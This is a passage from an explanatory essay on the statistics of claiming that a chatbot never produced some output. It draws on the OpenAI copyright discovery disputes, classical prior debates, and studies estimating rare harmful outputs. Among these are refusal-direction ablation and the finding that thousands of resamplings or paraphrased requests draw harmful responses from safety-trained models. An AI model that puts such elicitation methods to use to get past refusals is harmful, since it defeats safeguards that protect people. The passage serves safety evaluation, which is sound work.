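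OpenAI can fairly call a rate of about one in 800,000 rare, even though it implies tens of thousands of occurrences.

### Deleted, replaced and redacted conversations

In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. They allege that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, and destroyed billions more that users had deleted or had chosen not to save. They say it also destroyed nearly all the logs from its API, the interface that software developers use. They allege that some of the deletion continued after May 2025, when Magistrate Judge Wang (2025) ordered the company, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete.

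The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations, which had disappeared before it produced the sample, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. They put the total at 10 percent of the sample, though their figures add up to nearer 9 percent. They argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched material from the web.

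The plaintiffs' third complaint is about redaction. OpenAI first produced the sample with 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, about 950 per conversation. It supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026, a week before the end of fact discovery, the stage when the two sides exchange evidence. The plaintiffs say this version still hides many of their names and web domains, which hampered their searches.

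OpenAI rejects the accusations. In August it replied that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued that the motion rests on routine practices and mischaracterises events. In 2025 OpenAI had argued that the few conversations it had destroyed could not make much difference to the plaintiffs' claims because it was keeping so many others.

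There seems to have been no ruling yet on the July motion, so the claim that OpenAI skewed the sample remains an allegation. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld that order in January 2026. The plaintiffs quote Wang as telling OpenAI at a hearing that month that its redactions had made the data "unusable". They also quote her finding that a pattern of objections had impeded the questioning of OpenAI's witness. In February she said it was still an open issue whether OpenAI had complied with her preservation order. *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that in March she told OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter against regurgitation, but put off deciding on sanctions.

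The date of the filter matters because the rate of hits may have changed when OpenAI introduced it. OpenAI says that the filter checks outputs, as the model writes them, against passages that its tests had shown the model was prone to regurgitate. If the filter works, conversations from after its introduction will understate how often ChatGPT regurgitated text before.

The available counts do not show this pattern. According to OpenAI, the authors' side searched 108 million conversations (presumably the 20 million plus the 88 million) for passages from books and found 31 hits. OpenAI's expert had found 14 in the 20 million alone. If the 31 include those 14, the other 88 million contain only 17, about a quarter of the rate in the 20 million, although one would expect more hits from before the filter. Perhaps the two sides counted different things, or one search missed more than the other.

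A rate estimate can still be useful when some records are missing. If the 1.7 million replaced conversations had contained regurgitated news at ten times the usual rate, the original sample would have had about 20 more hits. The estimate would have nearly doubled but remained tiny. A flat claim that an output never occurred would be false if even one of the missing conversations contained it.

In *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, the Southern District of New York ordered a direct test of whether leaving out temporary and deleted conversations skews a sample. OpenAI was to draw two samples of 5 million from a month of conversations in spring 2025, one from all the conversations and the other only from those that were neither temporary nor deleted by users. If people delete conversations that contain regurgitated articles more often than other conversations, the first sample should have more hits.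 The result is redacted in the plaintiffs' public filing.

This test used the sample size from *Concord*, which was calculated for an assumed rate of 60 hits per million. At 1.2 per million, each sample would contain about six verbatim hits, with a relative margin of around 80 percent, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference. Matching the 11.3 percent margin in *Concord* would take about 250 million conversations per sample. The chosen size makes more sense if the court wanted to compare something more common than word-for-word copying.

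### Hits that the search misses

The detection rate, d, is the share of true hits that a reader or search tool recognises. Redaction can lower it, for instance by hiding the newspaper's name that a search relies on. If each output is a hit with probability p, it is a recognised hit with probability pd. The rule of three puts an upper bound of about 3/n on pd, so the upper bound on p is about 3/(nd). If the analyst's tool recognises only half of the poison instructions, the bound doubles to 6 per million, or 600 in the log.

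The analyst can estimate the detection rate by planting known hits among the outputs and counting how many the tool finds. This estimate also comes from a sample, so it has its own uncertainty. If the tool finds all ten planted hits, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74 percent, by the same 95 percent standard. The planted hits also have to resemble real ones, which is difficult when nobody has seen a real one.

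An imperfect search of the whole log may support a claim of absence better than a perfect reading of a small part. The table shows how many instances of the output the analyst's log would have to contain for the chance of finding none to fall below 5 percent.

| Detection rate | Random 1% of the log | Whole log |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 1 |
| 90% | 332 | 2 |
| 50% | 598 | 5 |
| 10% | 2,995 | 29 |

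These figures assume that the tool misses each hit independently of the others, but real tools tend to miss whole kinds of hits. A search for the common names of poisons will overlook every set of instructions that uses only chemical formulas, so finding nothing puts no upper bound on the number of those instructions.

If temporary chats are a tenth as likely as other outputs to enter the sample, and all the hits are in temporary chats, the true upper bound is ten times the calculated one. If temporary chats cannot enter the sample at all, the sample sets no bound on the hits in them. Missing records cause the same problem. If the company has deleted 1 percent of the analyst's log, or a million outputs, the clean sample still limits the hits in the surviving 99 million to about 300, but the deleted million could contain anywhere from zero to a million hits. Reading more of the surviving outputs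 would not narrow that range. The analyst would need separate evidence that the deleted outputs resembled the rest, such as a comparison made before the deletion, or would have to limit the claim to the surviving outputs.

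## How probable is it that the unread records are clean too?

Even with a complete log, a random sample and a perfect reader, the confidence bound allows up to about 300 hits and doesn't give the probability that there are none. To get that probability, the analyst has to combine the sample with a prior. Depending on the prior, the same clean sample can leave a clean log almost certain or very unlikely.

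### Laplace's rule of succession

In 1774 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how probable it is that an unbroken run of similar cases will continue. He used a uniform prior, which makes the unknown rate equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. On that assumption, after n clean outputs and no hits, the next output is clean with probability

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

By the rule of succession, after a million clean outputs the odds are about a million to one in favor of the next one being clean too.

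Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He took history to go back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and from that repetition alone he offered odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise tomorrow. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, complains that people usually quote this without the next sentence, where Laplace adds that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons.

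The rule also gives the probability that the next k outputs are all clean, which is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). For the analyst, this is 50 percent for the next million outputs, 9 percent for the next 10 million and 1 percent for all 99 million unread outputs.

### Broad's bag of counters

The English philosopher C. D. Broad saw how much this weakens claims about every case. In *On the Relation between Induction and Probability* (1918), he first argued that nobody can validly infer "all are" from "all observed so far are", whatever premise they add about the uniformity of nature. He concluded that at most we can infer that all of them probably are, and then asked how probable that is.

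He imagined a bag holding a known number of counters, of which an unknown number are white. Someone draws some of them without putting any back, and all are white. Broad assumed that every possible number of white counters was equally probable at the start, and that the hand was as likely to touch any one counter as any other. In the terms of the log, his result is that after a clean sample the whole log is clean with probability

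(n + 1)/(N + 1)

Zabell gives a short derivation. A clean log always produces a clean sample, so the probability that the log is clean, given a clean sample, is

P(log clean) ÷ P(sample clean)

where both probabilities are the ones the analyst held before reading anything. The log can contain any number of hits from 0 to N. That makes N + 1 possibilities, and the prior gives each a probability of 1/(N + 1). The sample can contain any number from 0 to n, and it turns out that the same prior makes these equally probable too, at 1/(n + 1) each. Dividing the first by the second gives Broad's formula. For the analyst it comes to 1,000,001/100,000,001, or about 1 percent.

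So the next output is almost certainly clean, even though the log almost certainly contains at least one hit. Both can be true because 99 million tiny chances of a hit can add up to a large one.

The sample has raised the probability of a clean log a millionfold, from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100. The result is still low because the starting probability was so low, which Zabell calls the "hidden baggage" of the uniform prior. Anyone who gives equal probability to every number of hits from zero to 100 million has already assumed that the log is almost certainly not clean, even though this prior looks like an admission of ignorance.

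Broad was mainly interested in laws of nature, such as the law that all crows are black, and he thought crows were a much harder case than counters. An observer may count the same crow twice, and crows might change colour. Nobody can observe future crows, or crows everywhere, so the observed ones are not what Broad called a "fair selection". There are also vastly more crows than anyone has seen. Only the last of these difficulties applies to the analyst's log.

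Broad also proved that an unfair selection can only lower the probability. Suppose the company had deleted a million of the 100 million outputs before the analyst drew the sample. By Broad's method, the probability that the remaining 99 million are all clean is about 1 percent, and the probability that the deleted million are all clean is 1 in 1,000,001. The probability that all 100 million are clean is then 1 in 99 million, barely higher than before anyone read any outputs. This seems too low, because the method treats the deleted outputs as unrelated to the others, although the same chatbot produced them all.

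### Priors meant to express ignorance

The uniform prior is one way of trying to express ignorance about a rate. The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys mentioned another in his *Theory of Probability*, first published in 1939. It gives each rate a weight proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which favours rates close to 0 or 1, and statisticians now call it Jeffreys's prior. Under this prior, before any records are read, the probability that the analyst's sample is clean is about 1 in 1,772, and the probability that the whole log is clean is about 1 in 17,725. Dividing the second by the first, as before, gives a 10 percent probability that the unread records are clean, given a clean sample. In general, this probability is close to the square root of n/N.

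A third prior, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, uses the weight 1/(p(1 − p)), which favours the extremes even more. Jeffreys thought it went too far, because after a sample of a single type it gives a probability of 100 percent that the whole population is of that type. The three priors therefore put the probability that the analyst's log is clean at 1, 10 and 100 percent.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback discuss the same problem in medicine in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. They consider a new contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans clearer, which 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the reaction rate at 1.8 percent. As they moved from the uniform prior towards Haldane's, the corresponding bound fell from 1.8 percent to arbitrarily close to zero. They also point out that all these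 priors put half their probability on rates above 50 percent, which would be absurd for a contrast agent. It would be equally absurd for the rate at which a chatbot gives poison instructions.

They recommend building a prior from what people already know. The old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, so they used that as the average rate for the new agent and assumed a 95 percent chance that the new rate was less than five times the old rate. With this prior, the upper bound after 167 patients without a reaction is 0.11 percent, about a sixteenth of the bound from the rule of three.

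This is good advice for estimating a rate, but it doesn't settle the flat claim. With the same prior, the log would have a 53 percent chance of being clean before any reading and an 82 percent chance afterwards. The two judgments behind the prior were about rates around 1 in 1,000. The curve fitted to them also sets the probability of rates below 1 in 100 million, which nobody had considered, and the chance of a clean log depends heavily on that probability.

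### Reserving some probability for zero

None of these priors gives any definite probability to a rate of exactly zero. Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch set out to fill this gap. In *On Some Aspects of the Theory of Probability*, their 1919 reply to Broad, they accepted his argument as it applied to laws that allow no exceptions. They wrote that experience alone could not make such a law reasonably probable, and that "some further datum is required".

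By 1921 Wrinch and Jeffreys had a remedy, which was to give the law itself a definite initial probability that does not shrink as the population grows (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015, *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*). Jeffreys later called Broad's result "preposterous", since it meant that nobody could be reasonably sure that apple trees will always bear apples. In *Theory of Probability* he supposes that he has seen one in 1,000 of the feathered animals in England. On Laplace's theory, the probability that all the feathered animals there have beaks would be about 1 in 1,000, which matches nobody's actual belief.

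Haldane supplied an explicit formula in 1932. Reserve a probability k for a rate of exactly zero and spread the rest evenly over all other rates. After n clean outputs, the probability that the rate is zero is

(n + 1)k/(nk + 1)

With k at 1 percent and a million clean outputs, this is 99.99 percent.

Zabell's calculation divides the probability that the whole log is clean by the probability that the sample is clean. Before any records are read, the rate has a 0.01 probability of being zero, in which case the sample is certain to be clean, and a 0.99 probability of being above zero, in which case the sample is clean only 1 time in 1,000,001. The sample's total probability of being clean is therefore 0.010001. The whole log's probability is almost exactly 0.01, because a positive rate adds next to nothing. Dividing 0.01 by 0.010001 gives 99.99 percent. Reserving only one in a million for a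 zero rate would still have given about 50 percent.

Now suppose the reserve is still 1 percent but the only alternative to zero is a rate of 1 in 10 million. At that rate, a million outputs are all clean about 90.5 percent of the time, so the sample's chance of being clean is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.905, or about 0.906. The log would contain ten hits on average and would almost never be clean, so its chance of being clean is still about 0.01. Dividing 0.01 by 0.906 gives a probability of about 1.1 percent that the unread records are clean, given a clean sample.

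Both calculations use the same reserve and the same sample, but they differ in how surprising a clean sample would be if the rate were not zero. An even spread puts half of its probability on rates above 50 percent and only 0.0003 percent on rates below 3 per million. An analyst with that prior was 99 percent sure that the sample would contain hits, so when it contained none, almost all of the probability moved to a rate of zero. An analyst whose only alternative to zero was a rate of 1 in 10 million expected a clean sample anyway and learned very little from getting one. Broad had already made the general point that a hypothesis gains most from a successful prediction when the outcome was otherwise unlikely.

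The table shows some cases in between, all with 1 percent reserved for zero.

| Rate if it is not zero | Chance of a clean sample at that rate | Chance that the log is clean, given a clean sample |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.0001% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.7% | 60% |
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 2.7% |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 1.1% |

The last column rises again for even rarer hits, because a log may contain none by chance. If the only alternative were a rate of 1 in 100 million, the log would have a 38 percent chance of being clean, but that chance would already have been 37 percent before the analyst read anything.

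A single alternative rate is artificial, but the gap doesn't depend on it. In *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) consider priors that cover every rate and put more weight near zero as α grows, with an average rate of 1/(α + 1). A clean sample of n records then multiplies the odds that the rate is exactly zero by n/α + 1. For the analyst, this factor is about a million if the average rate is one half, 2 if it is about 1 in a million, and 1.1 if it is about 1 in 10 million.

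### Cautious priors that backfire

Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn against choosing the most cautious prior when unsure which one to use. Their example comes from Smith's family. His newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. To work out whether she was ill, her parents needed to know how often the test gave a false positive, and so far it had never given one.

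The rule of three puts the upper bound on the false-positive rate at 3 in 13,000. About one baby in 250,000 has the disorder, so using that bound gives Casey a slightly less than 2 percent chance of having it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback formed a prior from information about the test and the views of medical experts. Combining it with the data gave an average false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000, which raised Casey's chance of having the disorder to about 5 percent. Using the upper bound had therefore understated the danger to Casey, although it had looked cautious. Winkler and his colleagues conclude that it is better to be candid than conservative, by which they mean using all the available information and reporting the whole range of uncertainty.

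Winkler, Smith and Fryback also report the opposite advice. In 1997 the statisticians Jovanovic and Levy recommended a family of priors for samples with no cases, with the uniform prior at one end as the "most conservative" choice. The uniform prior does give the highest upper bound on the rate within that family, but Winkler and his colleagues reply that the choice of family is arbitrary.

Jovanovic and Levy's advice is at least easy to follow for an upper bound on the rate, because everyone agrees which direction is cautious. It is difficult to apply to the flat claim, because the uniform prior can give either a very low or a very high probability. On its own, it gives the analyst's log a 1 percent chance of being clean, the lowest figure among the priors without a reserve. Once the analyst reserves 1 percent for zero, spreading the rest uniformly gives 99.99 percent, the highest figure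 in the table. That is because the uniform prior puts most of the remaining probability on rates that almost any clean sample would rule out. A harder test would compare the flat claim with rates too low for the sample to detect.

### What could justify the reserve?

Reserving no prior probability for a rate of exactly zero is not neutral either. As Zabell points out, someone who gives a general law no prior probability is certain that it is false, and no evidence can change their mind. It therefore seems reasonable to reserve some probability for zero, but that leaves open how much to reserve and which other rates to consider.

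The nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan thought that people are right to bring in knowledge from elsewhere. Wagenmakers and colleagues quote his remark that probabilities based on repetition alone are "merely minima". Someone who already believes, from long experience of other things, that nature follows uniform laws may learn as much from the first case of a new kind as others would from many. Wrinch and Jeffreys gave an extreme example. If we already know that either every member of a class has one property or every member has another, finding a single member with only the first property shows that they all have it. Broad (1920), in *The Relation between Induction and Probability*, likewise held that induction seems to need a proposition about nature as well as the laws of probability.

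An analyst might know something similar about chatbots, for instance that any chatbot able to give poison instructions does so at least once in 100,000 outputs. A million clean outputs would then be strong evidence that this chatbot never does. But the analyst would have to learn this by studying other chatbots or how this one works.

Background beliefs of this kind can also be wrong. One of Haldane's examples of a law that deserved some probability was that no hydrogen atom has an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1. He presented the paper in December 1931, and within weeks the American chemist Harold Urey and his colleagues announced the discovery of deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an atomic weight of about 2. Roughly one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium, and chemists had handled vast numbers of these atoms without noticing them.

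A language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so a rate of exactly zero is hard to defend unless some mechanism excludes the output. But the log can be clean even if the rate is above zero. At a rate of 1 in 10 billion, a log of 100 million outputs would be clean 99 percent of the time, so the analyst could reserve probability for all rates that low or lower. They would still need a reason to think the rate might be that low.

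The sample cannot provide that reason. Zabell quotes the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1922 that a generalisation needs some initial probability "obtained from some other source than the instances examined". An analyst who set a large reserve because the sample was clean, and then used the same sample to raise it further, would count the evidence twice. A clean sample also cannot show which rates the analyst should consider as alternatives to zero, since a million outputs will usually be clean whether the rate is zero or 1 in 10 million. If 1 in 10 million is the only alternative, an analyst who wants to be 95 percent sure that the log is clean after seeing a million clean outputs has to be 94.5 percent sure before reading any of them.

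## What happens to the claim as the sample and the log grow?

An analyst who is not satisfied with a million clean outputs can strengthen the flat claim by reading more of the log. Meanwhile, people keep using the chatbot, which makes the log longer and weakens the claim.

### Reading more, recording more, or both

Suppose first that the log stays at 100 million outputs. After the first million clean outputs, the 95 percent upper bound is 299 hits in the log. The bound falls to 29 after 10 million clean outputs, to 5 after 50 million, and to zero once the analyst has read the whole log without finding a hit.

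Now suppose the analyst still reads only 1 million outputs, but the log holds 1 billion. The sample is then 0.1 percent of the log, and the bound rises to 2,995 hits. In practice the evidence is even weaker, because 900 million of those outputs didn't exist when the analyst drew the sample. Anyone who repeats "it never occurred" a year later is making a stronger claim on the same evidence, and has to assume that the new outputs contain hits at the same rate as the old ones, although the chatbot, its users or its filters may have changed.

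A company might instead decide to read a random 1 percent of everything, however large the log becomes.

| Outputs in the log | Outputs read | Upper bound on the rate | Upper bound on hits in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 million | 3 per million | 299 |
| 100 million | 10 million | 0.3 per million | 29 |
| 100 million | 50 million | 0.06 per million | 5 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 3 per million | 2,995 |
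| 1 billion | 10 million | 0.3 per million | 299 |
| 10 billion | 100 million | 0.03 per million | 299 |

Under this policy, each tenfold increase in the log lowers the upper bound on the rate tenfold but does not change the upper bound on the number of hits. A random 1 percent sample has a 99 percent chance of missing any given hit, whatever the size of the log. Broad's formula also still gives a probability of about 1 percent that the log is clean. The company can truthfully report that hits look rarer every year, but it is no closer to showing that there were none.

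If the chatbot produces hits at some fixed rate, the analyst will eventually find one under this policy. At a rate of 1 in 10 million, the sample from a log of 100 million contains 0.1 hits on average. The sample from a log of 10 billion contains ten, but the full log then contains about a thousand. On average, the first hit the analyst reads will be the hundredth the chatbot has produced.

### Any fixed rate above zero

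A log of N independent outputs is clean with probability (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for a sample. If p is above zero, 1 − p is below 1, so this probability approaches zero as N grows. For small p, it is close to e^(−Np), where Np is the average number of hits in a log of that size. At a rate of 1 in 1 billion, a log of 100 million outputs is clean 90 percent of the time, a log of 1 billion is clean 37 percent of the time, and a log of 10 billion is clean about one time in 22,000.

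The average number of hits approximates the chance of at least one hit only when the average is well below 1. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use this approximation for a million queries a day, each with a 1 in a million chance of a harmful output. The average is 1 harmful output a day, so they treat the chance of at least one as approximately 1. The chance is actually 63 percent, so more than a third of days would pass without a harmful output. Over a week, the chance of at least one is 99.9 percent.

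The probability of a clean log falls to zero if the rate stays above some positive level, but it may not if the rate keeps falling. Suppose the rate is 1 in 1 billion for the first 100 million outputs, and engineers halve it for each further 100 million. The average number of hits is 0.1 in the first batch, 0.05 in the second, and so on, for a total that never exceeds 0.2. However long the chatbot runs, the chance that no hit occurs stays above 80 percent. A company that improves its model quickly enough may therefore never see the output, but it can't infer from the size of its log that it never will.

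### Why a language model's rate is rarely zero

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens of thousands of them. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ (sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j)

Here z is a token's score and T is the temperature, which controls how varied the outputs are. Because e raised to any power is positive, every token has a positive probability at every step. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also positive.

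Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens much less likely, but doesn't exclude them as long as it stays above zero. A token whose score is 10 below the top score is about 1/22,000 as probable as the top token at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.2, the ratio is about 2 in 10^22. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), so every other token has a probability of exactly zero.

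Truncated sampling also produces exact zeros. In top-K sampling, the software keeps the K most probable tokens at each step, gives every other token a probability of zero, and rescales the probabilities of the kept tokens so that they add up to 1. With K = 10, any output that includes the eleventh most probable token at some step is impossible. Computers also store numbers with limited precision, so a small enough probability may round to zero.

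None of this necessarily makes a hit impossible. Top-10 sampling still allows up to 10^128 different outputs of 128 tokens, and poison instructions can take many forms. The rate would be zero only if, for every prompt a user might send, every form included at least one excluded token.

### Proving that the rate is above zero

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) show in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that, for some prompts, harmful outputs remain possible even under top-K sampling. They treat all possible responses to a prompt as the branches of a tree, with one token at each fork. The probability of a harmful response is the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful branches. There are far too many branches to check, but the sum over any subset of the harmful ones cannot exceed the total, so it is a lower bound. Unlike a confidence bound, it involves no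 chance of error.

To find harmful branches quickly, the search follows a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) that separates harmful responses from harmless ones. If the direction separates them poorly, the search finds fewer branches and the bound is lower, but still correct. Once a partial response counts as harmful, all its continuations do too, so the search can stop there.

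They compared the search with ordinary sampling, giving each a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful response in any of the tabulated comparisons, which is unsurprising because its reported upper bounds imply that it drew only about 11 to 95 responses each time. The search usually found a positive lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. The last column below shows how many repetitions of the same prompt would be enough for a 95 percent chance of at least one harmful response. Fewer may suffice, because the true probability may be higher than the bound.

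| Model and request | Temperature | Lower bound on the probability | Repetitions that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, robbing a bank | 0.4 | 1.3 × 10^−6 | 2.2 million |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients for a bomb | 1.0 | 4.3 × 10^−7 | 7 million |
| Llama 3.2 3B, hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 1.0 | 4.3 × 10^−8 | 70 million |
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive | 1.0 | 2.3 × 10^−14 | 130 trillion |
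| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive | 0.4 | 3.6 × 10^−34 | 8 × 10^33 |

All five bounds show that a hit is possible, but some count much more strongly than others against the claim that none occurred. If people sent the bank-robbery prompt to Llama 100 million times, the log would almost certainly contain hits. At the Phi-4 bound for a temperature of 1, a log of 100 million responses would have only about a 2 in a million chance of containing a hit. The true probability might be much higher, since this is only a lower bound.

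At a temperature of 0.2, the search returned a lower bound of zero for Phi-4, but this does not show that the model was safe at that setting. Temperature does not change the ranking of the tokens, so any harmful branch that top-10 sampling allows at 0.4 is also allowed at 0.2, with a smaller probability. Either the search failed to reach such a branch or its probability was too small to register.

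The bounds also depend on a broad definition of harm. A response to the explosives requests counted as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names, even if it wasn't very useful. Each bound also applies to a single prompt. If 10,000 of the outputs in a log were responses to the bank-robbery prompt, the lower bound would guarantee only a 1.3 percent chance that any of them counted as harmful. Nazeri and colleagues leave extending the bounds to a distribution of prompts for later work.

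### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more

An analyst relying only on a low rate of bad outputs would need to know that the rate is below about 1 in 2 billion to be 95 percent sure that a log of 100 million outputs is clean. Establishing this by the rule of three would take about 6 billion clean outputs, sixty times as many as the log contains. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate very low rates from far fewer outputs.

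One of these is importance sampling. The researcher samples from an altered process in which hits are common, then weights each hit by its probability under the original process divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose an altered chatbot gives poison instructions in half of its outputs, and the original chatbot is 50 million times less likely to produce each of those texts. A thousand outputs from the altered chatbot would include about 500 hits, each counting as one 50-millionth of a hit, so the estimated rate for the original would be about 1 in 100 million. As Dorman and colleagues explain, the altered process must be able to produce everything the original can. Otherwise, the estimate leaves out any hits that only the original produces.

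Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on cases where they could check the answers. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. A token's rate was the fraction of inputs for which the model gave it the highest score. They measured the true rates of thousands of tokens by running each model on 2^32 inputs, or about 4.3 billion. For each model and kind of input, they then picked 256 tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 billion. Each method had to estimate these rates with only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would almost always return zero and, as they point out, could not distinguish a rate of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

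They tried two forms of importance sampling. The first samples input tokens more often if they tend to raise the target's score, and chooses the token at each position independently. The second takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, and can find tokens that matter only in combination. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

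Wu and Hilton also tried Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which estimates the rates without needing to find any hits. It splits the model's internal activation for each input into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. From 65,536 inputs, it makes about 4.3 billion artificial activations and counts how many would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which may not be true in a real model. It did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. They remain interested in such methods because searching for hits can fail even when the rate is easy to work out. For example, if a model applied a cryptographic hash function to its input, nobody could find an input that led to a given output, but one could still calculate the output's probability by treating the hash as random.

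### When the estimate is zero

Many of the raw estimates in that experiment were zero. The scoring rule depended on the ratio between the true rate and the estimate, so an estimate of zero would have had an infinite error. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens. Someone with a real chatbot could not make this adjustment because they would not have those true rates.

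*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the test on the same models and inputs with a score that stays finite at zero. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that triggered them. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Every token in the test had occurred among the 4.3 billion inputs, so each estimate of zero was wrong. A more sophisticated search that finds nothing can therefore mislead an analyst just as a clean sample can.

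Parulekar and Liu propose a third method, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 1 in 10 activations passes a first threshold, 1 in 10 of those passes a second, and so on, then 1 in 1 billion passes all nine thresholds. At each threshold, the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the rest, and shifts the copies at random before the next step. The method relies on a fitted model of how activations are distributed, and its estimates were sometimes far too low where that model was wrong.

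The ranking of the methods depends on which errors matter more. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did best because it tends to overestimate. An underestimate is the dangerous error for someone about to claim that an output never occurred, so Quadratic Logit Decomposition might be the better choice for them even though it is less accurate.

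All these experiments concern a single token from a small model that uses greedy decoding. The results for the rarest tokens are also uncertain, because a token with a rate of 1 in 1 billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full responses from five larger models that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. They first sent each model 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick it, and collected 10,000 responses to each request. A second language model judged whether each response was harmful.

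| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A tester who made each request once, with greedy decoding, would have seen Llama-3.1-8B refuse more than 98 percent of the requests. For about three-quarters of them, 10,000 attempts were enough to get a harmful response.

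Some of these hits may be mistakes by the judge. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless response in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would show at least one "harmful" response even from a perfectly safe model. The result for Olmo suggests the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's responses, because a steady false-alarm rate above about 1 in 50,000 would have flagged more than the 17.9 percent of requests observed. But the rarer the real hits are, the more likely any given flag is a false alarm, so an analyst who finds a single apparent hit in a large log should read it before giving up the flat claim.

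To estimate the probabilities with fewer responses, Angell and colleagues built less safe versions of each model by weakening the direction in its activations associated with refusing. To keep responses close to what the original might write, they could blend the altered model with the original or switch back to the original partway through a response. Their estimates from 1,000 responses by the altered model mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses. Overall, they report that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses.

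That comparison leaves out requests that produced no hit in 10,000 ordinary responses. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 would usually be left out. The experiment therefore supports the estimates down to about 1 in 10,000 but gives little evidence about much lower ones, such as the 5 × 10^−12 they report for one request to Phi-4. The method also requires the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which outsiders don't have for most commercial chatbots.

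Slight changes of wording made a large difference to the estimated probability of harm. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more persuasive. Qwen2.5-7B's estimated harm probability was 0.0 for one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, but 0.14 for a paraphrase that asked about degrading someone on the basis of gender. A probability close to zero for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about a log in which users ask the same thing in many ways.

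### Forecasting from near misses

A developer may want to know the risk over millions of prompts that nobody has sent yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Anthropic, forecasts this risk from a small set of test prompts, even if none of them produces a hit. The study measures each prompt's probability of producing a hit, called its elicitation probability, and extrapolates from the prompts with the highest probabilities.

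For each prompt with elicitation probability p, they calculate the score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p does. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, predicts that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ becomes nearly a straight line as ψ increases. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. If the test set has 1,000 prompts, the line runs from scores that about 1 prompt in 100 exceeds to scores that about 1 in 1,000 exceeds. Extending it gives the score that 1 in 100,000 should exceed, and so the most dangerous prompt to expect among 100,000.

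From the same line, they also forecast what they call the aggregate risk. If a deployment consists of n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each one once, this is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

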